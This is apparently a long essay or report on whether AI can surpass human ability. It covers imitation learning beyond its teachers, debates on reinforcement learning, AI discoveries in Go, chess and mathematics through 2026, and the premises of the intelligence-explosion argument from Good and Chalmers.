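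Machines have the advantage, as Moravec wrote in 1998, that each customer's copy of a trained program is "born" fully educated, while animals learn individually. In 2019 Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages and found that speech carries about 39 bits of information a second. Reciting K2-Horizon's weights at that rate would take nearly 5,000 years, while a ten-gigabit network connection copies them in ten minutes. The comparison overstates the machine's advantage, since a good pupil works out much of a subject from a few hints. Still, a profession whose members could all have the best member's skill within hours would be very unlike any human one, even if each member thought just as a person does.

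### How an imitator can beat its teachers

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows how a system trained to imitate people can outperform them. The result depends on how the software uses the network's probabilities to choose among options. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is a setting called temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A low temperature favours the most likely option.

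Suppose that in some chess position, average players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six worse moves 10% of the time. A perfect imitator of these players learns those probabilities.

| Temperature | Chance of playing the best move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 98% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% |

At temperature 1, the imitator is as weak as the players it imitates. Lowering the temperature makes it favor their most common moves, in effect like a majority vote. This reduces mistakes that differ from player to player, but it can't correct a mistake that most players share. If 60% of players fall into the same trap and 40% find the best move, lowering the temperature to 0.5 cuts the imitator's chance of playing the best move from 40% to 31%.

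Zhang and colleagues tested this with small networks that learned chess only by predicting the moves in online games. Networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at a rating of around 1500 when the temperature was near zero. The improvement came mostly from a few positions, presumably those where an ordinary player blunders. But a network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suspect that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated one who makes random mistakes, but that more than random mistakes separates a 1500-rated player from a 2000-rated one. They add that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

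Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, add two more ways a model can outperform the people it learns from. They invented a world of fictional facts, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained a small language model on text generated by these experts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, and wrong in different ways, the model got more than 80% right through the voting effect. When experts share the same errors, a model can still beat every one of them if people write mostly about what they know, so that lawyers supply most of the text about law. It can also combine facts when no single expert knows all of them.

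People occasionally connect findings from separate papers too. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood flow to the fingers, have unusually viscous blood. Nobody had connected the two findings, so Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later gave the idea some support.

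All three routes raise the limit on ability well above that of any one person, but a large, patient committee of the same people could also take them. They amount to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence. However, combining known facts has no clear stopping point, since much research consists of it.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning might remove the ceiling, because it rewards a right answer however the model got there. Researchers actively dispute whether it does so in practice. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) started the dispute with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, in which they gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is right.

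Imagine a test of two problems. Before reinforcement learning, a model solves the first on 5% of attempts and the second on 2%. Afterwards, it solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, its average score rises from 3.5% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the old model would almost certainly solve both, while the new one would solve only the first.

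Yue and colleagues found roughly this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a 32-billion-parameter original was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. For 24 of 25 school mathematics problems that the original rarely solved, it gave at least one correct answer with valid reasoning, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's solutions extended the range of problems it could solve. Verma's result with small models fits the same pattern, with better first attempts after training but fewer problems solved in 64 attempts.

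Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain one cause. A common training method compares each attempt at a problem with the average of its group and reinforces those that did better. If every attempt fails, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem. Cai and colleagues therefore gave models a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at the edge of their ability, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated this for three rounds. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5. Some of that gain presumably came from the teacher's solutions.

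Some experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to do. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia published ProRL, in which they trained a small model for an unusually long time on a wide range of puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that on invented programming tasks, models went a long time without success and then suddenly found strategies that the original model lacked. Tasks that required a different kind of approach remained the hardest. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a half-trained model improved both its success rate on the first attempt and its success rate within 32 attempts.

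Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, largely reconcile the two sides. They trained tiny models from scratch on arithmetic word problems of 2 to 10 steps, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length made the models more reliable but didn't increase how many problems they could solve given 128 attempts at each. The same training on problems of 11 to 14 steps, which the models could occasionally solve, did increase that number, even for problems of up to 20 steps. The models could apply a skill in a new setting, such as schools instead of zoos, only if they had seen enough of that setting in pretraining. They succeeded when 1% of the pretraining text concerned it and failed when only 0.1% did.

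So the answer depends on what a model can already do. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes having the components of a solution from ever producing a complete one. It describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which models that had learned two operations separately then learned, through reward alone, to apply one to the result of the other. But in Qu's own tests, small models that could reliably perform every operation learned nothing if they never happened to produce the whole solution. A few worked combinations were enough to get them started, much as they are for most human pupils.

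It is also unclear what should count as "already in the base model". Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with astronomically many attempts, even random tokens would eventually produce the right answer, just as the clerk in the universality argument can find any proof by listing every string. If a model would write a certain proof once in a billion billion attempts, and training makes it routine, then training has added an ability in any sense that matters to someone who wants the proof. These experiments used small models and at most a few thousand attempts, so we can't infer from them how much of the mathematical ability of a system like GPT-6 Astra came from reward.

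### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, think AI systems can learn only so much by imitating people and will get past that limit by learning from experience. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that human text can't contain discoveries nobody has made yet, and that companies either have used up most of the human data that can improve a strong model or soon will. Human judges impose a limit too, because a system rewarded for impressing an expert can't learn a strategy the expert fails to appreciate. They contrast a cook who grades a cake recipe on paper with someone who eats the cake and says whether it was good, since only the eater's feedback can favour a recipe that every cook would have rejected.

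AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs a computer can check, started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more through its own practice. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing itself, without any human games.

Both systems received perfectly accurate feedback almost instantly. Silver and Sutton want to extend the method to rewards such as a patient's resting heart rate or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. But these respond slowly and change for many reasons at once, so a system would get useful feedback only a few times a year, and it would often be unclear which of its actions had helped. Their case is strong for mathematics, programming and anything that a good simulator covers, but much more speculative for medicine or climate policy.

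If Silver and Sutton are right, the argument from origin will get stronger with time, since each round of practice makes human text a smaller part of what formed the model. They think it very unlikely that human language is the most efficient medium for thought, and expect self-taught systems to find others. There are already small signs of drift. In 2025 OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research published chains of thought from o3 that repeatedly used words such as "illusions" and "overshadow" in ways no English speaker would. Nobody has established whether those words contributed to the reasoning or were noise that training had never penalised.

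## What AI discoveries in games and mathematics show

AlphaZero never saw a human game, so it had to work out what it knew about chess and Go from the rules and its own practice. If practice can carry a system past what people have written, some of its discoveries should contain ideas that people would not have had. The duller possibility is that AI only reaches sooner what people would have found anyway. Nobody can rerun history without the machines, but four questions help in judging a particular idea:

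- Did it surprise the experts?
- How far is it from earlier work? A new combination of known methods is closer than a new concept.
- Can people learn it once they see it?
- Did the system choose the question, or did people?

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation. Go players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo pressed down on one of Lee's stones from the fifth line in from the edge. Players normally did this from the fourth line or lower, because a stone on the fifth seemed to give away too much territory along the side. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. Lee took more than ten minutes to reply. He lost that game and went on to lose the match 4–1.

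DeepMind first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, and that network gave AlphaGo's move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo played it anyway because its search through possible continuations rated the outcome highly. A second network, trained on games that AlphaGo had played against itself, helped to evaluate those continuations. The move therefore came from search and practice against itself rather than from imitating people.

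But people also play moves that are very unlikely according to a model that predicts human play. On move 78 of the fourth game, Lee wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's, and he went on to win. AlphaGo had also put the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000.

Professional Go players soon learned from the machines. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) used a later Go program to evaluate 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play improved after AlphaGo appeared. Players also tried more new moves, and these were better than earlier novelties. Some of the improvement probably comes from memorised openings, but players can't rely on memory alone in the middle of a game.

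AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned only from self-play, rediscovered many of the standard human corner sequences. Later in training, it replaced some of them with its own variants. Much of what people knew about Go evidently reflects the game itself, so any strong player would discover it.

### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, directly tested whether people can learn concepts from a machine. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from inferior ones it had considered. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept and kept only those that were new and teachable. As evidence that a concept was new, it had to fit AlphaZero's own games better than human games. To check that it was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version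 of AlphaZero on a few positions illustrating the concept and tested whether it then chose better moves in other positions of the same type.

Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and tried a new set. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves the second time, with gains of roughly 6 to 42 percentage points. Each set had only a dozen or so puzzles, so these gains amount to between one and five extra puzzles.

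This evidence is encouraging but thin. No comparison group practised on ordinary puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from warming up or getting used to AlphaZero's style of play. The teachability test had also removed most of the candidates before any grandmaster saw them. The experiment shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero learned, but leaves open how much of the rest they could learn.

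An idea is within human understanding if people can learn it, however long that takes. Finding an idea is harder than following it. Most students who learn calculus would never have invented it, but that doesn't make Newton a different kind of mind from theirs. Similarly, a machine whose ideas people keep learning looks like an exceptionally able reasoner of the human kind. The clearest sign of strong superhumanity would be an idea that works but that nobody can ever understand, however long they study it. That is hard to establish, because at first such an idea would look the same as a badly explained one.

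### Number theory applied to dots on a page

Mathematics provides better cases than games because experts can compare a proof line by line with earlier work. Progress has been very fast. Models first solved five of the six International Mathematical Olympiad problems in mid-2025, and in July 2026 mathematicians verified Claude Fable 5's solution of the Jacobian conjecture overnight (Fortune, 2026).

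The first historically significant proof by an AI model came in May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). In 1946, Paul Erdős had asked how many pairs of points on a flat sheet can be exactly one unit apart, given the number of points. He conjectured that a suitable grid was close to the best arrangement. An internal OpenAI model found a better one, which gains about 1% more pairs than the grid each time the number of points doubles. At that rate, it takes about 70 doublings to have twice as many pairs as the grid, but Erdős had conjectured that essentially no such gain was possible.

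The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* reports that the model built its arrangement with algebraic number theory, which studies number systems larger than the whole numbers. The model kept the scale fixed and moved to a richer number system at each step. The mathematician Will Sawin says that the obvious approach, taking larger and larger pieces of a single number system, only leads back to Erdős's grid. He writes that no human had seen why the model's approach should work.

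Thomas Bloom, who studies Erdős's problems, listed what a person would have needed to find the proof. They would have had to spend serious time on the problem, bet that Erdős was wrong and look for a disproof, think of moving his construction into other number systems, and know a specialised branch of number theory well. Each condition is ordinary, but few people would meet all four. On Bloom's account, the model's advantage was patience and breadth, which are differences of degree. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* likewise describes the proof as a clever combination of existing ideas, with no new technique. Human mathematicians learned the idea and improved on the result within weeks.

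GPT-5.4's solution that year of another Erdős problem, number 1196, was so compact that Jared Lichtman of Stanford called it a "Book Proof", Physics World reports. The term refers to Erdős's saying that God keeps a book of the perfect proofs. By contrast, Claude's August result on the zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis, came after 650 failed ideas, with 60 subordinate copies of Claude doing the vetting, according to Scientific American.

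*OpenAI Model's Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (mjtsai, 2026) quotes the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, who observed in August that the most notable AI results tended to be examples or counterexamples. Persistent search suits such problems well, because one success among thousands of failures is enough. This pattern changed with the autumn's results.

### A new construction for an old conjecture

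On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the company had given a single model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with one prompt each, and that a solution took about three hours of computing on average. The model therefore made progress on fewer than a tenth of the problems. One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

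The conjecture concerns long lists of equations, each of which gives the difference between two unknowns on a clock with *p* hours. According to the conjecture, even when some assignment of values satisfies 99% of the equations, finding one that satisfies just 1% is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. Many results about the limits of approximation follow from it.

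Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that she considers the proof's central construction completely new. In a talk announcement on Planet Musings (2026), a site that collects scientists' blogs, she calls the innovation a new code construction, "Hadamard with a noise test".

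A code here is a way of writing a message with so much redundancy that someone can tell whether the encoding is valid by reading only a few places. The Hadamard code records whether the sum of each possible selection of the message's bits is odd or even, so 10 bits become 1,024. A noise test compares an encoding's values at two slightly different places. Specialists had used Hadamard codes and noise tests for decades, but they lacked this construction and the analysis showing that it works. Moshkovitz also identified smaller ingredients that she thinks will be useful elsewhere, including a simple quadratic expression that behaves like a linear one.

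This is the best evidence so far of a new mathematical idea from an AI system, because it comes from someone who knew exactly what people had tried. It is also evidence that people can learn such an idea. Moshkovitz found the write-up hard to read, but after studying it for a few weeks with Khot, other specialists and GPT-6 Astra, she could explain the proof at a whiteboard.

### Human groundwork

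Some of the year's most publicised results relied more on earlier work than the announcements suggested. In September OpenAI's model showed that a fluid obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed if an outside force pushes it in the right way. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, says the key ideas came from Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba, according to Scientific American. In November Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a stronger result that needs no outside force.

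Quantum Yang–Mills theory, a similar case, describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI announced a proof on October 26 but at first gave access only to five outside experts, including Michael Douglas and the Nobel laureate David Gross. The experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), they wrote that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work the proof relies on.

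That work solved only part of the problem. *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, a blog post, quotes Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, who set the problem as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. They expected that known methods could construct the theory in a finite space, but knew of no way to extend it to an infinite one, which the prize requires. The model's proof therefore went further than two leading experts knew how to go in 2000. Alpöge and Ethan Sussman were working on the same problem with AI and had a much longer draft.

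The conclusion did not surprise physicists much. In a post on Planet Musings, the physicist Matt Strassler wrote that most experts already believed the theory made sense because of experiments. He cared more about the mass gap, the question of why the theory has no massless particles. That half of the prize problem was still open in late November.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is a formula whose zeros, the inputs at which it equals zero, determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Each zero is a complex number, with a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. One of the October manuscripts proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8.

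For example, there are about 5 × 10⁷⁷ primes below 10⁸⁰. Leaving aside small factors, the October result guarantees that the standard estimate is off by no more than about 10⁷⁰, and the full hypothesis would lower that limit to 10⁴⁰.

Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found many familiar ideas in the October proof. People had toyed with these ideas but had not put them together. Others soon used the proof's method. In a post on Planet Musings, John Baez describes how Dean Cureton and Jesse Thorner proved a similar statement for a much larger family of zeta functions, one for each number system of a certain kind.

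Alpöge announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude, on November 20. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent groups confirmed it the next day. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces Alpöge's account of who contributed what. Alpöge says that he brought two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a similar situation for the real problem, and that Claude then overtook him.

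The proof derives from an argument that Sergei Stepanov devised in 1969 for an easier version of the hypothesis. Stepanov wanted to show that a certain set of points was small, so he built a polynomial that is zero many times over at each point. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats. If it is zero ten times over at every point in the set, the set has at most ten points.

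Repeated zeros come from calculus, which has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Claude proposed a chain of √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, or a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge expected this line to astonish his colleagues.

According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, said in March that the hypothesis would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between two previously unlinked areas. Alpöge's account sounds more like a connection. Keating's first impression was that the ingredients were completely different from those of the October proof. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to say whether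 this was a conceptual breakthrough or a very large use of existing techniques.

On the same day, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released an unfinished proof of more than 900 pages, which he had worked on for almost 12 years without AI. According to a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, considered the draft credible, with no major gaps, and said its approach was completely different from Alpöge and Claude's. If Masullo can finish it, a person will have proved the most famous result of the year at nearly the same time as Claude. Claude would then have used a different method and worked much faster, but it would not have reached a result that people could not.

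Masullo's draft is also a reason to be careful with claims about what people could never have thought of. In late November Claude proved that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of computation. Amnon Shashua, a computer scientist who founded Mobileye and now runs an AI company, says in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that a human mathematician would never have thought of using the tools Claude chose, and he compares the moment to the "alien" moves of DeepMind's Go programs. The proof may look as strange as he says, but people said much the same of move 37, and professionals later learned from the programs that played such moves.

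### Who asked the questions

People posed all of these problems. Riemann, Erdős and Khot had even conjectured the answers to theirs, though Erdős was wrong. In its prompts for the October release, OpenAI told the model to produce a full solution even if the problem was open.

The division of labour was similar in Google DeepMind's December 2 proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts the statistics of class groups. A class group measures how badly a number system fails to have unique factorisation, the property that lets us write 12 as a product of primes only as 2 × 2 × 3. In one common family of number systems, the conjecture predicts that the size of the class group is a multiple of 3 about 44% of the time. According to Radar Digital, a team of agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, an expert on class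 groups who had earlier contributed to Feng, Trinh and colleagues' *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (2026). The proof is only days old, and specialists have had little time to judge whether its ideas are new.

Choosing a question is a large part of research. Mowshowitz concedes in *New Math from OpenAI* that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at making conjectures. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* notes that mathematicians have usually found new conjectures while struggling with old ones, and raises the concern that new conjectures will run out if machines take over that work.

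There are early signs that models can also help formulate questions. A doctoral student in theoretical physics at Caltech, writing on Planet Musings, often finds it harder to turn a physical intuition into a well-defined question than to prove the answer. The student reports that Claude Opus 5.5 is much better than earlier models at suggesting which theories might apply to a half-formed and possibly mistaken conjecture. This is one person's experience, and the student still supplied the problem. But choosing a good question is harder to reward automatically than proving a theorem, so models' current weakness at it may come as much from training as from any fixed limit.

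### Solving and understanding

In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published the letter *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that a solved problem is only a proxy for what mathematicians want, which is understanding. They warned that the industry's race to solve problems could undermine the field's purpose, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

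Proving a hard theorem used to be a good proxy for understanding it, because a mathematician who proved one nearly always understood why it was true, as did anyone who had checked the proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean software can certify a proof that nobody has followed. Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts that Claude had worked out. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, said in Hindustan Times that mathematicians knew it was correct but "we just don't know what the proof is".

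The medallists' point is mainly about what mathematics is for, and it is compatible with either view of AI. It bears on whether AI is a different kind of intelligence only if mathematicians fail to understand its proofs. So far, they have been catching up. Defector reports that the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis soon shrank from 17 million lines to 300,000, and then to 76,000, and that Fields medallists were beginning to understand it. Most of the original length was therefore unnecessary. Strassler makes a related comparison between Julian Schwinger and Richard Feynman, physicists who did some of the same calculations. Schwinger used elaborate methods that few could follow, while Feynman found easy ones and is the more famous.

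Mathematicians also value building theories, which means inventing concepts that make a question easy to ask and its answer natural. For example, before someone invented negative numbers, 2 − 3 had no answer, however fast anyone could calculate. Nobody has yet identified a concept of that importance in an AI proof, though mathematicians have had little time to look. Moshkovitz's new code is a smaller invention of the same general kind.

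### The 1911 test

Demis Hassabis has proposed a harder test of originality, asking whether a system trained only on what was known in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Current models are trained on so much published work that any surprising idea they produce may come from a forgotten paper. The test avoids this problem because no paper from before 1911 contains general relativity.

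Much of the material for general relativity already existed, however. Einstein had argued that a person in a closed box can't distinguish gravity from acceleration. Riemann had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and others had developed the calculus that goes with it. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. The missing idea was that gravity is the curvature of space and time. Anyone running the test would have to word the prompt carefully, because asking for a theory of gravity as curved spacetime would give away the hardest part. After Einstein explained his approach in Göttingen in the summer of 1915, the mathematician David Hilbert reached essentially the same equations within months.

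The test would also be difficult to carry out. Current models are trained on trillions of tokens, and far less text than that survives from before 1911, so a failure might only show that the model was too weak. Synthetic text could fill the gap, but today's models would have to write it, and the answer is in their training data and could leak into what they write.

The test measures whether a machine can do what the most original people do. A person has already derived the theory, so passing would not show that the machine can discover things people can't. Nor would a machine be less human-like for failing, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

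Quantum gravity is a version of the test in which the answer can't leak, because no one knows it. Physicists have been trying to find a theory since the 1930s, and an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic one, according to Defector. Strassler adds that even if a model invented seven consistent theories of quantum gravity, physicists would need experiments to find out which of them, if any, describes our universe.

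## The argument for an intelligence explosion, premise by premise

AI systems that can do research in mathematics may also be able to do research on AI. If they become better at it than people, they could build better systems, which could build better ones still. The statistician I. J. Good published the classic version of this argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that people would never need to invent anything again.

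Good wanted an intelligence explosion. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and he expected one by 2000. In a sentence reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he wrote that machines were faster and more accurate than people at routine calculation but less imaginative. Faster calculation alone would therefore not make a machine ultraintelligent by his definition.

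### The argument in steps

The philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010):

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

Each step holds only if there are no "defeaters", Chalmers's term for things that would prevent it, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to build the next system. He allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, and wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years. The second step depends on how people build the first human-level AI, and the third on whether more intelligent systems are also better designers.

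### Three schools of thought

Not everyone who writes about a singularity has this argument in mind. Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the risks of advanced AI, sorted ideas about the singularity into three schools, which cover most authors in and around transhumanism, the movement to overcome human biological limits with technology.

| School | Main advocate | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
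| Accelerating change | Kurzweil | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Change follows smooth curves, from which one can read the dates of future inventions |
| Event horizon | Vinge | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody less intelligent can predict anything about that future |
| Intelligence explosion | Good | Intelligence creates technology, which can then increase intelligence | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement, like a nuclear chain reaction |

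Yudkowsky, who belongs to the third school, points out that the schools' core claims support each other but their strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends today's curve of computing prices to 2099 assumes that smarter designers won't change the curve, which contradicts the third school, and claims to know what those designers will achieve, which contradicts the second. Kurzweil's date of 2045 has both problems.

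The event horizon school's strong claim goes too far. A weak chess player can confidently predict that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict its next move. Similarly, people might foresee some of what a superhuman mind would achieve without knowing how it would do it.

Yudkowsky also mentions that the Extropians, an early transhumanist group, once defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. He objects that this is only a definition, because nothing follows from it.

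### Faster without being wiser

People often confuse Good's idea with what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, an argument he traces to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Suppose a team of human-level AI designers needs two years of its own working time to double the speed of computers, and each time it moves onto the faster computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The team now thinks twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. All the doublings, however many there are, fit within four years, because 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on never exceeds 4.

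The laws of physics rule out infinite speed, but ordinary delays would end the explosion much sooner. Suppose each new generation of chips also takes six months to manufacture, however fast its designers think. Ten doublings then take nine years instead of four, with manufacturing adding the extra five. After that, each doubling takes six months of manufacturing and almost no design time, so the explosion turns into steady exponential growth. Real delays are roughly this long or longer. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months and that building a new chip factory takes years.

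After ten doublings, the designers would think 1,024 times as fast as they did at the start and could do a decade's thinking in under four days, but they wouldn't think any better. This is weak superhumanity, and Chalmers deliberately defines intelligence so that speed alone doesn't count towards it. An intelligence explosion requires each generation to think better than the last, and it could happen slowly, with ten years between generations. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion would be most dramatic together. If each generation were twice as fast and also 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence would pass any finite level within the same four years, physics permitting.

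Current AI could produce something like a speed explosion without a new kind of thinking, because its owners can already run many fast copies of it. Whether it could produce the intelligence explosion Good described depends on the three steps.

### Human level and uneven ability

Chalmers gave two main arguments for the first step. The brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to copy it in software. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Developers instead used machine learning, which Chalmers had mentioned as another possible route.

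The objection that language models only reproduce patterns doesn't block this step by itself. Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by what a system does, because a machine that produced superintelligent results would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. So the objection matters to his argument only if it implies that the systems will fail at some tasks.

Uneven ability is a bigger difficulty. "At least as intelligent as an average person" makes sense only if people and machines can be ranked on one scale, and there is no clear way to rank a system that does research-level mathematics but can't manage many ordinary freelance projects. Chalmers anticipated this and restated the argument without the word "intelligence". His version requires an ability that people can build into machines at a level above their own, and that makes whoever has more of it proportionately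 better at building machines with still more. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate. Other abilities that we care about must also increase along with it.

This version suits current AI better. The first step is easier because a machine doesn't have to match people at everything before the process can start. But the conclusion is also narrower, because an explosion in programming ability might not bring a similar improvement in social judgement. Chalmers replies that a designer can build a machine with an ability the designer lacks. Deep Blue's engineers, for instance, could not have beaten Kasparov. So an AI that was poor at negotiating might still design a good negotiator, provided it could tell which of its designs negotiated well.

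### Whether training on human text can be extended

Chalmers calls a method of making minds extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but he notes that it isn't obviously extendible, since having better sex doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain in software has the same limitation, because a more accurate copy is only more like the original. He expected machine learning to be extendible, since engineers could improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer.

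Pretraining on human text teaches a network to predict what people write, which can be much harder than writing it. So the goal can point beyond human ability, even though pretraining can look more like copying a brain. To predict the next number in a table of experimental results, a network would need information that the scientists got only by doing the experiment. A perfect predictor would therefore need far more information than any of the people who wrote the text had.

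Getting a model to use that knowledge is a separate problem. A model that continues an average essay will write more average text, however much it knows. And imitation alone won't make a model much more capable than a large committee of those it imitates.

Reinforcement learning is the more clearly extendible part. A proof checker rewards a correct proof even if no person could have found it, and AI systems have already solved open problems. The second step has largely happened in mathematics. Reinforcement learning is harder to extend for work that only a person can judge.

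Some AI research is easy to check. A program can measure a new model's loss, its speed and how many coding problems it solves, so a company can reward an AI for improving these numbers. It is much harder to reward an AI for noticing that the numbers measure the wrong thing.

### Whether better systems build better systems

The third step rests on Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, it takes 49 generations to exceed a hundred times the starting intelligence. But if a 10% gain leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21% above where it began.

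Chalmers defends the thesis with the example of Alan Turing. He says a relatively small difference in ability was enough for Turing to design a computer while an average person designed nothing of importance. But Alonzo Church and Emil Post also reached equivalent ideas about computation in 1936, so those ideas would probably have emerged around then without Turing. His ability may have mattered less than the work he could build on.

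A model from the economics of growth turns the thesis into something researchers can measure. Let *S* be the level of AI software, meaning how much a system can do with a given amount of computing, and *R* the amount of research effort. Suppose that

growth rate of *S* = *a* · *R*^λ · *S*^(−β)

Here *a* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but if λ is 0.6, progress is only about 1.5 times as fast, because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, an effect Allen and Greaves call the complexity brake.

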